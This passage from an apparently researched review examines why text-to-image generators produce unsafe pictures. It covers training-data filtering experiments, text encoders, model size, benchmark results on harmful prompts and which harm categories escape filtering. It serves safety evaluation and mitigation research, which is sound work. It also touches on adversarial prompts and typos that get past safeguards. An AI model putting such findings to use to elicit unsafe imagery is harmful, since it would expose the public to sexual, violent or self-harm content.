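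Generation settings that change along with the version also make it harder to trace a difference to its cause. According to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), cutting the number of sampling steps to 16 raised the rate of nudity by about 10% on average for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a version of FLUX, and variants of both with added protection.

Researchers can avoid all this by training the models themselves and changing one thing at a time.

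### Seven training sets for one design

Friedrich and colleagues studied the effect of training data using PRX, an open generator with a 1.2-billion-parameter backbone and a frozen T5-Gemma text encoder. They collected 7.94 million captioned images and labeled each one with LlavaGuard, which flagged 96,000 (1.2%). They then trained PRX from scratch on seven versions of the dataset, using the same settings and random seed each time. Each run lasted 100,000 steps with a batch size of 256 images.

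The team reached the higher unsafe shares in the large sets by adding copies of the 96,000 unsafe pictures. The smaller sets are random samples, except for the last one in the table, whose million pictures include all 96,000 unsafe ones. The final column gives the share of generated pictures that LlavaGuard flagged. The prompts were the same 10,000 that the team gave to the 17 open-weight models.

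| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures, including copies | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Unsafe output rises with the share of unsafe pictures in the training data, most steeply when that share is small. Raising the share from 0% to 1.2% increases unsafe output by 4.0 points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% adds only 0.9. A developer whose data is 5% unsafe would therefore gain little from halving that share, and most of the benefit would come from removing the last percent or two.

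Friedrich and colleagues summarise the results with a curve, in which $p$ is the unsafe share of the training data and $q$ the unsafe share of the output, both in per cent:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}.$$

The fitted curve levels off at about 27% and accounts for 94% of the variance. It has four adjustable numbers and the experiment has only four different unsafe shares, so it can pass through the average result at each share whatever the true shape is. Any curve through those four averages would account for 94%. At an unsafe share of 1.2%, the curve gives 21.9%, more than the 20.6% measured on the full collection, because the two smaller sets pull the average up. The levelling off is clear from the table alone, but the exact ceiling is a guess.

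### Share, number and repetition

A training set with a larger share of unsafe pictures usually contains more of them too, but the seven sets make it possible to separate the two effects. The full collection and the last set in the table contain the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, which make up 1.2% of the full collection and 9.6% of the last set. The rate of unsafe output is 20.6% for the full collection and 26.2% for the last set. The full collection also contains eight times as many unsafe pictures as the million-picture sample with the same 1.2% share, yet their rates differ by less than a point, a difference the team attributes to chance based on its test. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the rate depends on the share of unsafe pictures, not their number.

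There is a complication. All seven models trained for the same number of steps, so the share also determines how often a model sees an unsafe picture:

$$\text{showings} = p \times 256 \times 100{,}000.$$

This gives about 310,000 showings at 1.2% and 2.5 million at 9.6%. Training on the full collection used each unsafe picture about three times, while training on the last set used the same pictures about 26 times. The higher rate could come from this repetition.

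To check, the team trained another model for 200,000 steps on data with an unsafe share of 0.6%. By the end it had been shown about 310,000 unsafe pictures, as many as the 1.2% model after 100,000 steps. Its unsafe rate on a sample of 4,000 prompts was 18.8%, compared with 20.0% for the 1.2% model, a gap of only about 1.4 standard errors. The second half of the run is better evidence, because the rate stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% while the number of unsafe pictures shown doubled. The unsafe share seems to set the level at which the rate settles, though this rests on a single training run.

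The two sets with a 9.6% share contain the same distinct unsafe pictures, and the models were trained on those pictures about equally often, but one set has nearly nine times as many safe pictures as the other. The unsafe rates are 26.4% and 26.2%, so a greater variety of safe pictures made almost no difference when the unsafe share stayed the same. The model trained on only 100,000 pictures had a higher unsafe rate than expected from the share, but it was trained on each picture 256 times and its output was less varied, so it is a poor guide to normal training.

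A filter that removes a given fraction of the unsafe pictures should therefore work about as well on eight million pictures as on one million. Nobody has repeated the experiment at a scale close to that of the five-billion-picture collection that Stable Diffusion's developers drew on.

### Harmless prompts and kinds of harm

The share of unsafe training data had no visible effect on pictures made from the 1,000 harmless prompts. LlavaGuard flagged 12 of the pictures from the model trained on 0% unsafe data, nine at 1.2%, ten at 5% and five at 9.6%. On the harmful requests, the rate rose from 18.3% to 29.2%. Friedrich and colleagues describe contamination as invisible to benign users. But the comparison between 0% and 1.2% used too few pictures to detect an increase of about half a percentage point, which would mean many more unsafe pictures on a popular service. The experiment also covers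 only training from scratch. Unfiltered preference data did affect pictures made from neutral prompts, perhaps because it comes last and the model has little chance to learn anything else afterwards.

For harmful requests, the effect depends on the kind of harm. The table gives the percentage of all generated pictures that LlavaGuard placed in each of six categories, for the four large training sets. The second column is calculated from the published shares.

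| Category | Unsafe pictures in the full collection | 0% | 1.2% | 5% | 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 26,800 | 2.71 | 4.54 | 5.06 | 5.07 |
| Sexual content | 13,200 | 2.39 | 3.20 | 3.70 | 3.88 |
| Violence | 13,700 | 4.98 | 5.47 | 6.42 | 7.11 |
| Weapons and drugs | 36,000 | 2.92 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Hate | 3,100 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Self-harm | about 200 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

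Across all seven training sets, nudity and sexual content in the generated images followed the unsafe share of the training data most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.96 each. The team found no significant correlation for hate or self-harm. The team suggests that a model has to see nudity to draw it, whereas hate depends on context that a model can put together from ordinary pictures. If so, filtering training data works best against sexual content, which fits the decline that Wu and colleagues saw in Stable Diffusion.

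The number of examples could also explain part of this pattern. The full collection contained only about 200 pictures of self-harm, so removing them could hardly have made much difference. When the team raised the unsafe share to 9.6%, it added equal numbers of copies from each category, so each self-harm picture appeared about 400 times. Self-harm in the output then rose from 18 pictures in 10,000 to 60, and hate from 45 to 121. Both increases are proportionally far larger than that for nudity, which rose from 454 to 507. However, it took an enormous number of copies to produce them. Training on a collection with thousands of different pictures of self-harm would show whether the category is insensitive to training data.

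Weapons and drugs fit neither account very well, since they make up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures but added only 0.8 points to the output. Filtering mainly the most common kind of unsafe picture would therefore have been a poor choice here.

### The unsafe output that filtering leaves

The model trained without any flagged pictures still had an unsafe rate of 16.6%. Friedrich and colleagues call this the floor, and they tested several explanations for it.

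LlavaGuard may have missed unsafe pictures when it filtered the data, so the team rebuilt the training set using only pictures that all four of its judges rated safe, discarding another 14.7%. The floor fell modestly, to 13.6%, and some of that drop may be chance variation, because repeated runs on the original filtered set differed by a couple of points. When the team compared two sets of 769,000 pictures, the floor was 13.8% with the stricter filter and 15.3% with the ordinary one.

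Unsafe pictures that LlavaGuard missed are unlikely to explain the rest. A majority of the other three judges flagged only 1.0% of the pictures it had passed. In the main experiment, adding 1.2% unsafe pictures to the training data raised unsafe output by four points, so missed pictures at about that rate could account for a few points of the floor but hardly all 16.6.

Alternatively, the judge may overestimate the floor. LlavaGuard flagged about 1% of the pictures from harmless prompts, so it rarely flags ordinary pictures by mistake. But pictures from harmful requests are harder to judge, and with two of the other judges, the floor was 9.2%. Human labels for a few hundred of these pictures would help establish the true floor.

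The floor also depends on where the training pictures come from. The main collection is synthetic, with three sources totaling 8.7 million pictures. FLUX generated 7.7 million of them and Midjourney generated the rest. PRX is therefore related to FLUX through its training data, much as a student model is to its teacher. Anything those generators rarely produced, because of their own training or filters, would also be rare in the collection.

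With safe real pictures from the web instead, the unsafe rate rose to 23.1%, too large a change to be explained by variation between runs. Realism may not be the cause, because web pictures also differ in subject and caption. But Stable Diffusion was trained on web pictures too, so its floor may well be closer to 23% than to 17% on a test like this one.

Friedrich and colleagues think that the backbone combines harmless things into harmful pictures. A generator trained on pictures of kitchens, knives, people and red paint has most of what it needs to produce a bloody scene. The team inferred this from the failure of the other explanations and did not test it directly. Independent experiments provide some support, finding a much lower floor for things that a model can't assemble from familiar parts.

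Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, trained models with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1 on filtered and unfiltered data to test whether removing pictures of children would stop a generator from producing abuse material. As a harmless substitute for that material, they used pictures of a child wearing glasses. Filtering made these pictures harder to produce but did not prevent them. The filter had missed an estimated 6% of the pictures of children in one collection and 13% in the other, so the models trained on filtered data had still seen many pictures of children.

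Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a concept missing altogether from its training data, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. They tried the character's name and 20 descriptions of it, with five pictures for each description, and never got the character. The training data included many other cartoon cats, but this apparently did not help the model generate this one.

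Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, compared models trained with and without pictures of restricted concepts. On ImageNet, they treated 131 kinds of dogs and related animals as permitted and the other 869 categories as restricted. With a Stable Diffusion U-Net, a classifier recognised the requested restricted object in 67% of the pictures from the model trained on all the categories and 2% of those from the model trained only on the permitted animals. With a newer transformer backbone, the figures were 56% and 0%. In CC12M, a collection of web pictures, they restricted 11 concepts, including weapons, well-known characters and some harmless things. Excluding these concepts from training reduced the rate from 56.4% to 5.9%.

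So filtering the training data reduced restricted output by about 90% in the experiment on web pictures, and unsafe output by about 20% in Friedrich's experiment. Both fell despite different architectures and judges, but the experiments count different things. A request for a named object fails if the model has not learned that object. "Violence" covers many kinds of scene, and many of them contain only things that also appear in safe pictures. The filters also removed very different shares of the pictures, 38% of CC12M and 1.2% of Friedrich's collection.

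That difference also matters for how much filtering harms the model's other abilities. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of picture quality, but in the CC12M experiment, the score for following detailed harmless prompts fell from 84.2 to 79.3. Sundara Rajan and colleagues recovered about three fifths of this loss by using a separate set of weights to learn from the restricted pictures and removing those weights afterwards, though this led to a higher restricted rate (13.3%). The model had evidently learned useful things about pictures in general from the restricted ones. Creţu and colleagues saw a more specific loss on one of their two collections, where the filtered model was less likely to draw a playground when asked for one, presumably because most pictures of playgrounds have children in them. Stability AI's first filter for version 2 had a similar effect on pictures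 of people.

### Swapping the text encoder

Friedrich and colleagues also trained PRX with two other frozen encoders, on both the filtered and the unfiltered collection. One was CLIP ViT-L/14, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses, and the other was SafeCLIP, the safety-trained version of the same encoder.

| Text encoder | Unsafe output, 0% unsafe data | Unsafe output, 1.2% unsafe data | Effect of filtering (points) |
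|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% | 3.8 |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% | 3.4 |

SafeCLIP lowers the rate more than filtering does. The rate is 13.0% with SafeCLIP and unfiltered data, 16.6% with T5-Gemma and filtered data, and 9.6% with SafeCLIP and filtered data. Filtering helps almost as much with SafeCLIP as with T5-Gemma; the reduction is 0.6 points smaller, which is less than the standard error of that difference.

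The comparison between SafeCLIP and T5-Gemma overstates the effect of the safety training, because the two encoders also differ in every other respect. Plain CLIP is the fairer reference. The difference between T5-Gemma and plain CLIP accounts for 1.9 of the 7.0 points at the floor, which leaves 5.1 for the safety training. All four judges rate SafeCLIP as clearly safer than CLIP. Their results are less clear for CLIP and T5-Gemma, and the Stable Diffusion safety checker gives both the same floor of 9.2%. Models trained twice on the same data can also differ by a couple of points, so there may be no real difference between CLIP and T5-Gemma.

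This is relevant to Stable Diffusion 2.1, for which Stability AI replaced one ordinary encoder with another. Switching between CLIP and T5-Gemma changed the unsafe rate by at most 0.2 points, while filtering changed it by 2.6 to 2.8, as measured by the safety checker that Wu and colleagues also used. The filter is therefore a more likely explanation than the encoder for the improvement from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.1. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not include 2.1's encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-H, and Stability AI's training data was quite different.

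If the encoder can lower the floor this much, perhaps the harmful part of a request takes a simple form in the encoder's output that one could delete. Friedrich and colleagues averaged T5-Gemma's vectors for 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts and took the difference between the two averages as an "unsafe direction". If $v$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, and $c$ is a vector from the encoder, then

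$$c' = c - (c\cdot v)\,v$$

is the same vector without its component along $v$. The backbone then received $c'$ instead of $c$. With 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts, the unsafe rate was 15.6% before the change and 16.8% after it. Deleting a random direction instead gave 15.4%.

The failure rules out only the simplest version of the idea. The encoder may represent different kinds of harm in different directions, which largely cancel out in an average, or in ways that no single direction captures. The failure also doesn't show that the encoder is unimportant, since SafeCLIP had already lowered the rate. Friedrich and colleagues take the failure as a sign that the rest of the floor comes from the backbone, which is reasonable within these limits.

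*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) reports more success with a similar direction. It takes the average difference between safe and unsafe text in a language model, translates it for FLUX.1 schnell, and uses it to steer generation towards the safe side. This reduced unsafe output. The two results are compatible because pushing a request towards something safe is a stronger intervention than deleting one component of it. A direction can be useful for steering even if the model does not depend on it to draw harmful pictures.

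### Model size

Successive versions usually get bigger, so size could also explain a difference between them. Friedrich and colleagues trained a 3.6-billion-parameter version of PRX, three times the original size, once on the filtered collection and once on the unfiltered one. Its unsafe rates were 16.3% with filtering and 19.7% without, compared with 16.6% and 20.6% for the smaller model. Neither difference between the two sizes is as large as twice its sampling error. Filtering had about the same effect at both sizes.

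*Janus-Pro*, which writes text and generates pictures token by token with the same network, allows another comparison within one family. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) proposes a way to make such models safer, but also reports results for the unmodified versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It tests both versions on the 4,703 prompts of I2P and checks the images with two automatic classifiers, one for nudity and one for other harmful content.

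| Category | Janus-Pro 1B | Janus-Pro 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 12% | 9% |
| Violence | 39% | 32% |
| Hate | 38% | 28% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 36% |
| Illegal activity | 25% | 32% |
| Harassment | 31% | 23% |
| Shocking | 53% | 47% |

The larger model has the lower rate in six of the seven categories, and the unweighted average falls from 34% to 30%. Its rate for illegal activity is seven points higher, which is probably more than chance if the categories are of roughly equal size. The two models differ in more than size. In Janus-Pro one network serves as both text encoder and backbone, so the larger model also processes the prompt with more parameters, whereas the larger PRX kept the same encoder. The larger Janus-Pro may also produce fewer malformed images, which a classifier can mistake for shocking ones.

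Neither comparison suggests that size alone makes a generator less safe. But the range of sizes is narrow, since FLUX.2's backbone has 32 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as the larger PRX, and two sizes per family are too few to reveal a trend. If the rising unsafe rate among open-weight models has a common cause, it is unlikely to be size alone, though size may still matter because it lets a model learn more from additional data or longer training.

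### Perturbed and optimised prompts

Friedrich and colleagues call their 9,000 harmful prompts adversarial, but they count as harmful requests in this report. Many come from sites where people share prompts they have used. The experiment does not include misspelt versions of harmless prompts or token strings generated by a search program, so it can't explain why suffixes optimised on Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed on 2.1. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which some developers use in the last stage of training, and all its models have the same basic architecture.

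For perturbed prompts, *Robustness in Both Domains* tests the encoder more cleanly than any comparison of released versions. It trained CLIP encoders further on text with altered characters, so that a typo would change the resulting vectors less, and then put them into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL without retraining the backbones. With the original encoders, altering one or more characters made XL's pictures less similar to the original captions. The similarity stayed clearly higher with the new encoders. Since only the encoder had changed, it must be responsible for at least part of the fragility.

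The same authors measured how well the encoders alone can sort news articles by topic when a program alters the single most damaging character.

| Encoder | Correct, original text | Correct, altered text | Correct after further training, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 74.4% | 44.7% | 60.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 71.1% | 37.6% | 50.2% |

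ViT-H is much larger than the other encoder, yet it keeps only 53% of its original accuracy, while the smaller encoder keeps 60%. The two were also trained on different data, so this doesn't show that size makes an encoder fragile, but ViT-H's size clearly did not prevent the greater loss. Further training on altered text helped both encoders.

If results from sorting news articles carry over to image generation, Stability AI's change of encoder may have made version 2 more sensitive to typos, while the filter made it less likely to produce nudity. A direct test would give both versions the same misspelt prompts and count only those that both had drawn properly when spelt correctly. Separating the effect of the encoder from that of the backbone would require a third model with version 2's architecture and training pictures but version 1's encoder.

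## Testing whether a better grasp of prompts explains the difference

A better grasp of prompts could raise both a generator's robust accuracy and its unsafe generation rate, unless its training or a safeguard keeps the unsafe rate from rising. If this capability hypothesis is right, the same change may explain why one study finds newer versions more robust and another finds them less safe.

Almost no studies have measured both robust accuracy and harmful output on the same models. DALL·E 3's gain on spatial relations fits the first half of the hypothesis, but its filters make the second half hard to test. Xu and colleagues report both measures for three open models. Stable Diffusion XL ranks first for both robust accuracy and harmful pictures, Dreamlike second and Openjourney third. The hypothesis predicts that the two rankings will match, but with only three models they would match by chance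 one time in six. The rest of the evidence concerns only harmful requests.

### Eight open models in T2I-RiskyPrompt

Zhang and colleagues gave their 6,432 risky prompts to eight open models and counted how many prompts produced the risky element specified for them in at least one of two pictures. The table lists the models from weakest to strongest, with the percentage of prompts that did so. The middle column is an average calculated from the published rates.

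| Model | Explicit pornography | Twelve non-sexual categories | All fourteen categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.6 | 76.3 | 79.0 |
| PixArt-alpha | 20.8 | 83.6 | 77.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70.7 | 84.2 | 82.0 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 95.5 | 87.7 | 88.9 |
| CogView4 | 76.0 | 89.5 | 88.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 83.4 | 93.4 | 92.3 |
| Janus-Pro | 97.4 | 87.4 | 88.8 |
| HiDream | 78.1 | 91.5 | 90.3 |

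Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to be riskier. The rank correlation between strength and overall risk is 0.81. The strength ranking comes from a report by HiDream's developers, who ranked their own model first. However, moving one model would not remove the pattern.

Explicit pornography does not fit this explanation. The correlation there is only 0.10, because the weakest model has the highest rate and PixArt has by far the lowest. Zhang and colleagues found PixArt's pictures much tamer than the prompts, which they take as a sign of safety measures in the weights. They saw the same, to a lesser degree, in Stable Diffusion XL and 3. Simply filtering pornography out of the training data would produce similar pictures, so that could also be the cause.

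Within the Stable Diffusion line, the rate for explicit pornography fell from 97.6% in version 1.4 to 70.7% in XL, then rose to 83.4% in version 3. The average for non-sexual risks rose across all three versions. The pornography results fit the decline in nudity that Wu and colleagues found up to XL, but suggest that it did not continue in version 3.

The increases are largest where a picture needs several things arranged correctly. From version 1.4 to version 3, the rate for illegal trade rose from 52.6% to 91.6%, and for drugs from 74.1% to 98.7%. For political figures, where a likeness is enough, it rose only from 91.4% to 96.5%. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, although Janus-Pro, ranked second strongest, reaches only 54.9% on illegal trade.

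The choice of prompts weakens all of this evidence. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts to make them clearer, generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded prompts whose pictures lacked the risky element. They then tested those two models again with the same two seeds. This almost guaranteed high scores for both, and the filtering had removed any prompt that worked only on an older model. Wu and colleagues' selection had the opposite bias because it favoured prompts that had already worked on early versions of Stable Diffusion.

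Leaving out Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX raises the correlation for the other six models to 0.94, so the pattern does not depend on those two models' scores. It may still depend on which prompts Zhang and colleagues chose. They also ran the eight models on five older prompt collections and judged the pictures with two ordinary image classifiers. With these classifiers, the correlation between strength and risk is 0.79 on their own prompts but between −0.33 and 0.26 on the older collections. The difference therefore comes from the prompts, not from how the pictures were judged.

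One explanation is that the older prompts are often too muddled for a better grasp of language to help much. Another is that the filtering created the pattern. Running the clarified prompts without discarding any would show which is right. It would also be worth retesting Stable Diffusion XL at 1,024 pixels, the resolution it is designed for, because the team ran it at 512.

### Models that combine understanding and generation

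Leng and colleagues compared two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Large Turbo, with five combined models that understand text and pictures and also generate pictures: Bagel, Janus, Janus-Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. They gave all seven the same five prompt sets, with safeguards off, and report that the combined models produce more unsafe pictures because they understand the prompts better.

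On the 30 long template prompts, OpenAI's Moderation API labelled 61.3% of Janus-Pro's pictures unsafe and 30.0% of TokenFlow's, the highest and lowest rates among the combined models. The rates were 28.0% for Large and 20.0% for Turbo. With only 30 prompts, the difference between TokenFlow and Large is far too small to mean anything.

The next table gives percentages for all seven models. The first two columns show the two measures used earlier for Large and Turbo, each averaged over all the prompts. The last column comes from 50 prompts taken from 4chan.

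| Model | Unsafe, filter and Moderation API | Unsafe, multi-headed classifier | Damaged pictures, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 5.4 | 10.9 | 80.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 3.0 | 13.4 | 66.0 |
| Bagel | 12.4 | 21.9 | 4.5 |
| Janus | 16.7 | 15.8 | 4.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 13.1 | 22.8 | 0 |
| TokenFlow | 9.4 | 14.4 | 0 |
| VILA-U | 27.9 | 34.5 | 0 |

By every measure, all five combined models have higher unsafe rates than both diffusion models. However, TokenFlow is only one point above Turbo with the multi-headed classifier, and Janus has a lower rate than either diffusion model on both sets of template prompts.

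The result also conflicts with the previous benchmark, in which Stable Diffusion 3 was riskier than Janus-Pro. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses the same text encoders as version 3, so it is unlikely to be much worse at understanding prompts. However, Zhang and colleagues chose prompts that worked on version 3, whereas many of Leng's are raw message-board posts. On all five of the older prompt collections in Zhang's test, Janus-Pro was riskier than Stable Diffusion 3, which agrees with Leng's result. Which model looks riskier depends a good deal on how well the prompts are written.

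The gap between the two groups stayed about the same when prompts were longer and more detailed, though it should have widened if understanding were the main cause. After filtering, the gap was about 20 points with both short and long templates. The average unsafe rate fell from 24.0% to 17.0% for the diffusion models and from 43.9% to 38.1% for the combined ones. With the multi-headed classifier, the gap stayed at about 12 points. Bagel was the only model whose rate rose on either measure, from 26.7% to 32.7% after filtering.

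Detail did affect harmless pictures. When Leng and colleagues expanded ordinary captions, a detector of machine-made images recognised 79.9% of TokenFlow's pictures, down from 93.4%, while its accuracy on Turbo's stayed near 99.7%. The combined models apparently used the extra detail to make more convincing pictures, but this did not make their pictures unsafe more often.

Leng and colleagues also considered whether a combined model might make a harmful request worse by elaborating on it internally. They asked Bagel, Janus and Janus-Pro to rephrase the long templates and measured the toxicity of the rewritten text. The average score fell from 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247, so they stopped pursuing this explanation. The result does not support it, though rephrasing on request may differ from what a model does internally during generation.

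### When a low unsafe rate means inability

Suppose that an older and a newer version each generate one picture for the same 100 harmful requests, such as a bloody fight in a kitchen. The older version produces 30 pictures that show the requested scene at all, meaning people fighting in a kitchen, and 24 of those include the gore. The newer version produces 90 pictures of the scene, 45 of them with gore. Let $d$ be the share of pictures that depict the scene and $v$ the share of those that are unsafe. If every unsafe picture depicts the scene, the unsafe rate is

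$$u = d\,v.$$

| Version | Depicts the scene ($d$) | Unsafe among those ($v$) | Unsafe rate ($u$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30% | 24/30 = 80% | 24% |
| Newer | 90% | 45/90 = 50% | 45% |

The newer version is almost twice as unsafe by the usual measure. But when it draws the scene, it leaves out the gore half the time, compared with one time in five for the older version. The older version's unsafe rate is lower because it often fails to draw the scene, which someone could overcome by generating more pictures or choosing simpler words. The newer version as it stands still exposes the public to more unsafe images, so both $u$ and $v$ are worth reporting.

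The judge has to score the scene separately from its harmful element. Otherwise "depicts the request" and "unsafe" would mean the same thing, and $v$ would always be 100%. A low $d$ is also ambiguous, because a model might have learnt to draw something else when a request is harmful. A harmless twin of each request, with the same structure and setting, resolves this. If $d$ is equally low for the twins, the model can't draw such scenes, but if it is low only for the harmful versions, the model avoids them.

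Leng and colleagues' data on damaged pictures come close to testing this. Both diffusion models damaged about as many pictures for the harmless twins as for the harmful prompts, which suggests inability. If the same damage rates held for all 500 of the 4chan prompts, Large's filtered unsafe rate would rise from 2.7% of all its pictures to 13.5% of its intact ones, within the 10% to 15% range of four of the five combined models. Turbo's would reach only 4%. The multi-headed classifier reverses the order, giving 6% for Large and 22% for Turbo. Inability could therefore explain the whole gap for one of the diffusion models, but which one depends on the judge. VILA-U is well above both, at more than 35% on either measure.

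These damage rates are surprisingly high, given that people judged 77% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's pictures correct on GenEval's simple prompts. Even a harmless sentence about a couple hugging often produced garbled lettering. Leng and colleagues chose the 50 prompts for their complicated language, so the rate for the other 450 is probably lower. Someone should also repeat the test with other generation settings.

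The Chinese translations of the long templates are a clearer case. Neither diffusion model could follow them, so the unsafe rate of zero for both isn't evidence of safety. The rates for Janus and VILA-U were 18.3% and 24.3%.

### Models matched on harmless prompts

Another way to test the hypothesis is to compare models that are equally good at ordinary prompts. If grasp of prompts explains the unsafe rate, such models should be about equally unsafe. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) allows a rough version of this comparison. The researchers used a language model to turn captions from news photographs into harmful requests, then ran both the captions and the requests on five open models without filters. At least four people labelled each of 1,500 pictures, 50 for each model and type of prompt.

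The table shows the percentage of pictures that contained the requested harm. The first column gives each model's ImageReward score on the original captions. ImageReward is a program that predicts how much people will like a picture and how well it fits its prompt.

| Model | ImageReward, harmless captions | Sexual content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.65 | 36 | 58 |
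| Juggernaut-XL | 0.64 | 50 | 28 |
| AbsoluteReality | 0.45 | 54 | 4 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.43 | 66 | 60 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.20 | 32 | 22 |

General ability, at least as ImageReward measures it, does not determine a model's unsafe rate. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Juggernaut-XL have nearly the same ImageReward score on harmless captions, and so do AbsoluteReality and FLUX. Yet within each pair, the unsafe rates for self-harm differ by 30 points or more, over three times the standard error. For sexual content, FLUX has nearly twice the unsafe rate of Stable Diffusion 3.5 despite a lower score on harmless captions.

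The self-harm figures are compatible with a narrower hypothesis, that a T5 text encoder may help a model follow prompts that depend on who does what to whom. The two models with high rates, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, have a T5 encoder as well as CLIP. The other three have only CLIP-type encoders, since Juggernaut-XL and AbsoluteReality are fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion XL and 1.5 respectively. Depicting self-harm requires this kind of understanding, which news captions hardly test. A proper comparison would use harmless prompts as complex as the harmful ones.

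ImageReward can't replace a check on whether the requested content appears. On sexual prompts, its score fell for all five models. It fell most for AbsoluteReality, from 0.45 to 0.02, although more than half of that model's pictures showed the requested content. ImageReward probably penalises pictures for being explicit.

Among hosted products, Zhu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.96 between how well a generator's pictures match the prompt and how fully they realise the harmful purpose. This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks, because the same three judges gave both scores to the same pictures, and when the prompt asks for something harmful, the two scores measure almost the same thing. Nano Banana, Seedream 4.5 and Seedream 5.0 Lite match the prompt about equally well, but the share of their results with a harm rating above 4 ranges from 25% to 59%.

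A second analysis by Zhu and colleagues is more useful because it removes the average differences between generators and between prompts. Pictures with better text and data still achieved the harmful purpose more fully, with a correlation of 0.44. A company's general safety policy can't explain this correlation, but it could arise if judges gave tidy pictures higher scores.

### Filtering, safety policy and realism

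Less filtering of the training data can raise the unsafe rate without any change in ability, as Friedrich and colleagues showed by varying the data while keeping the design fixed. But it can't explain the whole pattern in Zhang's benchmark. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had no disclosed filter against adult content, had the highest unsafe rate for explicit pornography but the lowest average across the twelve non-sexual categories. Something else must have kept its rate low there, and the obvious candidates are the filtered selection of prompts and a weaker grasp of complex scenes.

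*Different safety policies* are harder to rule out. If developers suppressed nudity and neglected other harms, the results would look much like Zhang's table. Xu and colleagues found the highest rates in categories such as gambling and intellectual property, and suggest that developers either neglected these categories or found them too complex. Policy also has a large effect on models of similar ability. When Zhang and colleagues used an editing method called SPEED to suppress political figures in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate of risky prompts fell from 91.4% to 20.1%, while the CLIP score on 3,000 harmless prompts barely changed, from 30.97 to 31.01.

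Some of these methods also reduce a model's ability. Against copyrighted cartoon characters, TRCE cut the rate from 82.6% to 15.7%, with a CLIP score of 30.40. MACE cut it to 28.1%, but the CLIP score fell to 23.91, so part of its apparent protection may come from reduced ability. CLIP scores measure ability only coarsely, so it would also help to test whether the edited models can still draw ordinary people and harmless cartoon animals.

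A classifier's reaction to realism can't explain the differences in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study, because people labelled the pictures and agreed closely on sexual content and self-harm (kappas of 0.85 and 0.80). Giakoumoglou and colleagues also counted even mild depictions as unsafe, so a crude picture counted as much as a lifelike one if its content was recognisable. Realism could still explain the differences in the other studies, including Friedrich and colleagues' fine-tuning on safe pictures.

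The opposite experiment, varying the grasp of prompts while holding everything else fixed, has not yet been done. Varying model size is a poor substitute, since a larger backbone made no clear difference in Friedrich's test. It would be better to train one design twice on the same pictures, once with short captions from the web and once with long, precise ones. Both models would then receive disturbed harmless prompts, harmful requests and their harmless twins. If the hypothesis is right, the model trained on precise captions will have higher robust accuracy, a higher $u$, a higher $d$ for both the harmful requests and their twins, and about the same $v$. A higher $v$ would mean that the model had learned something about harmful content itself from the captions. Higher robust accuracy with no change in $u$ would count against the hypothesis.
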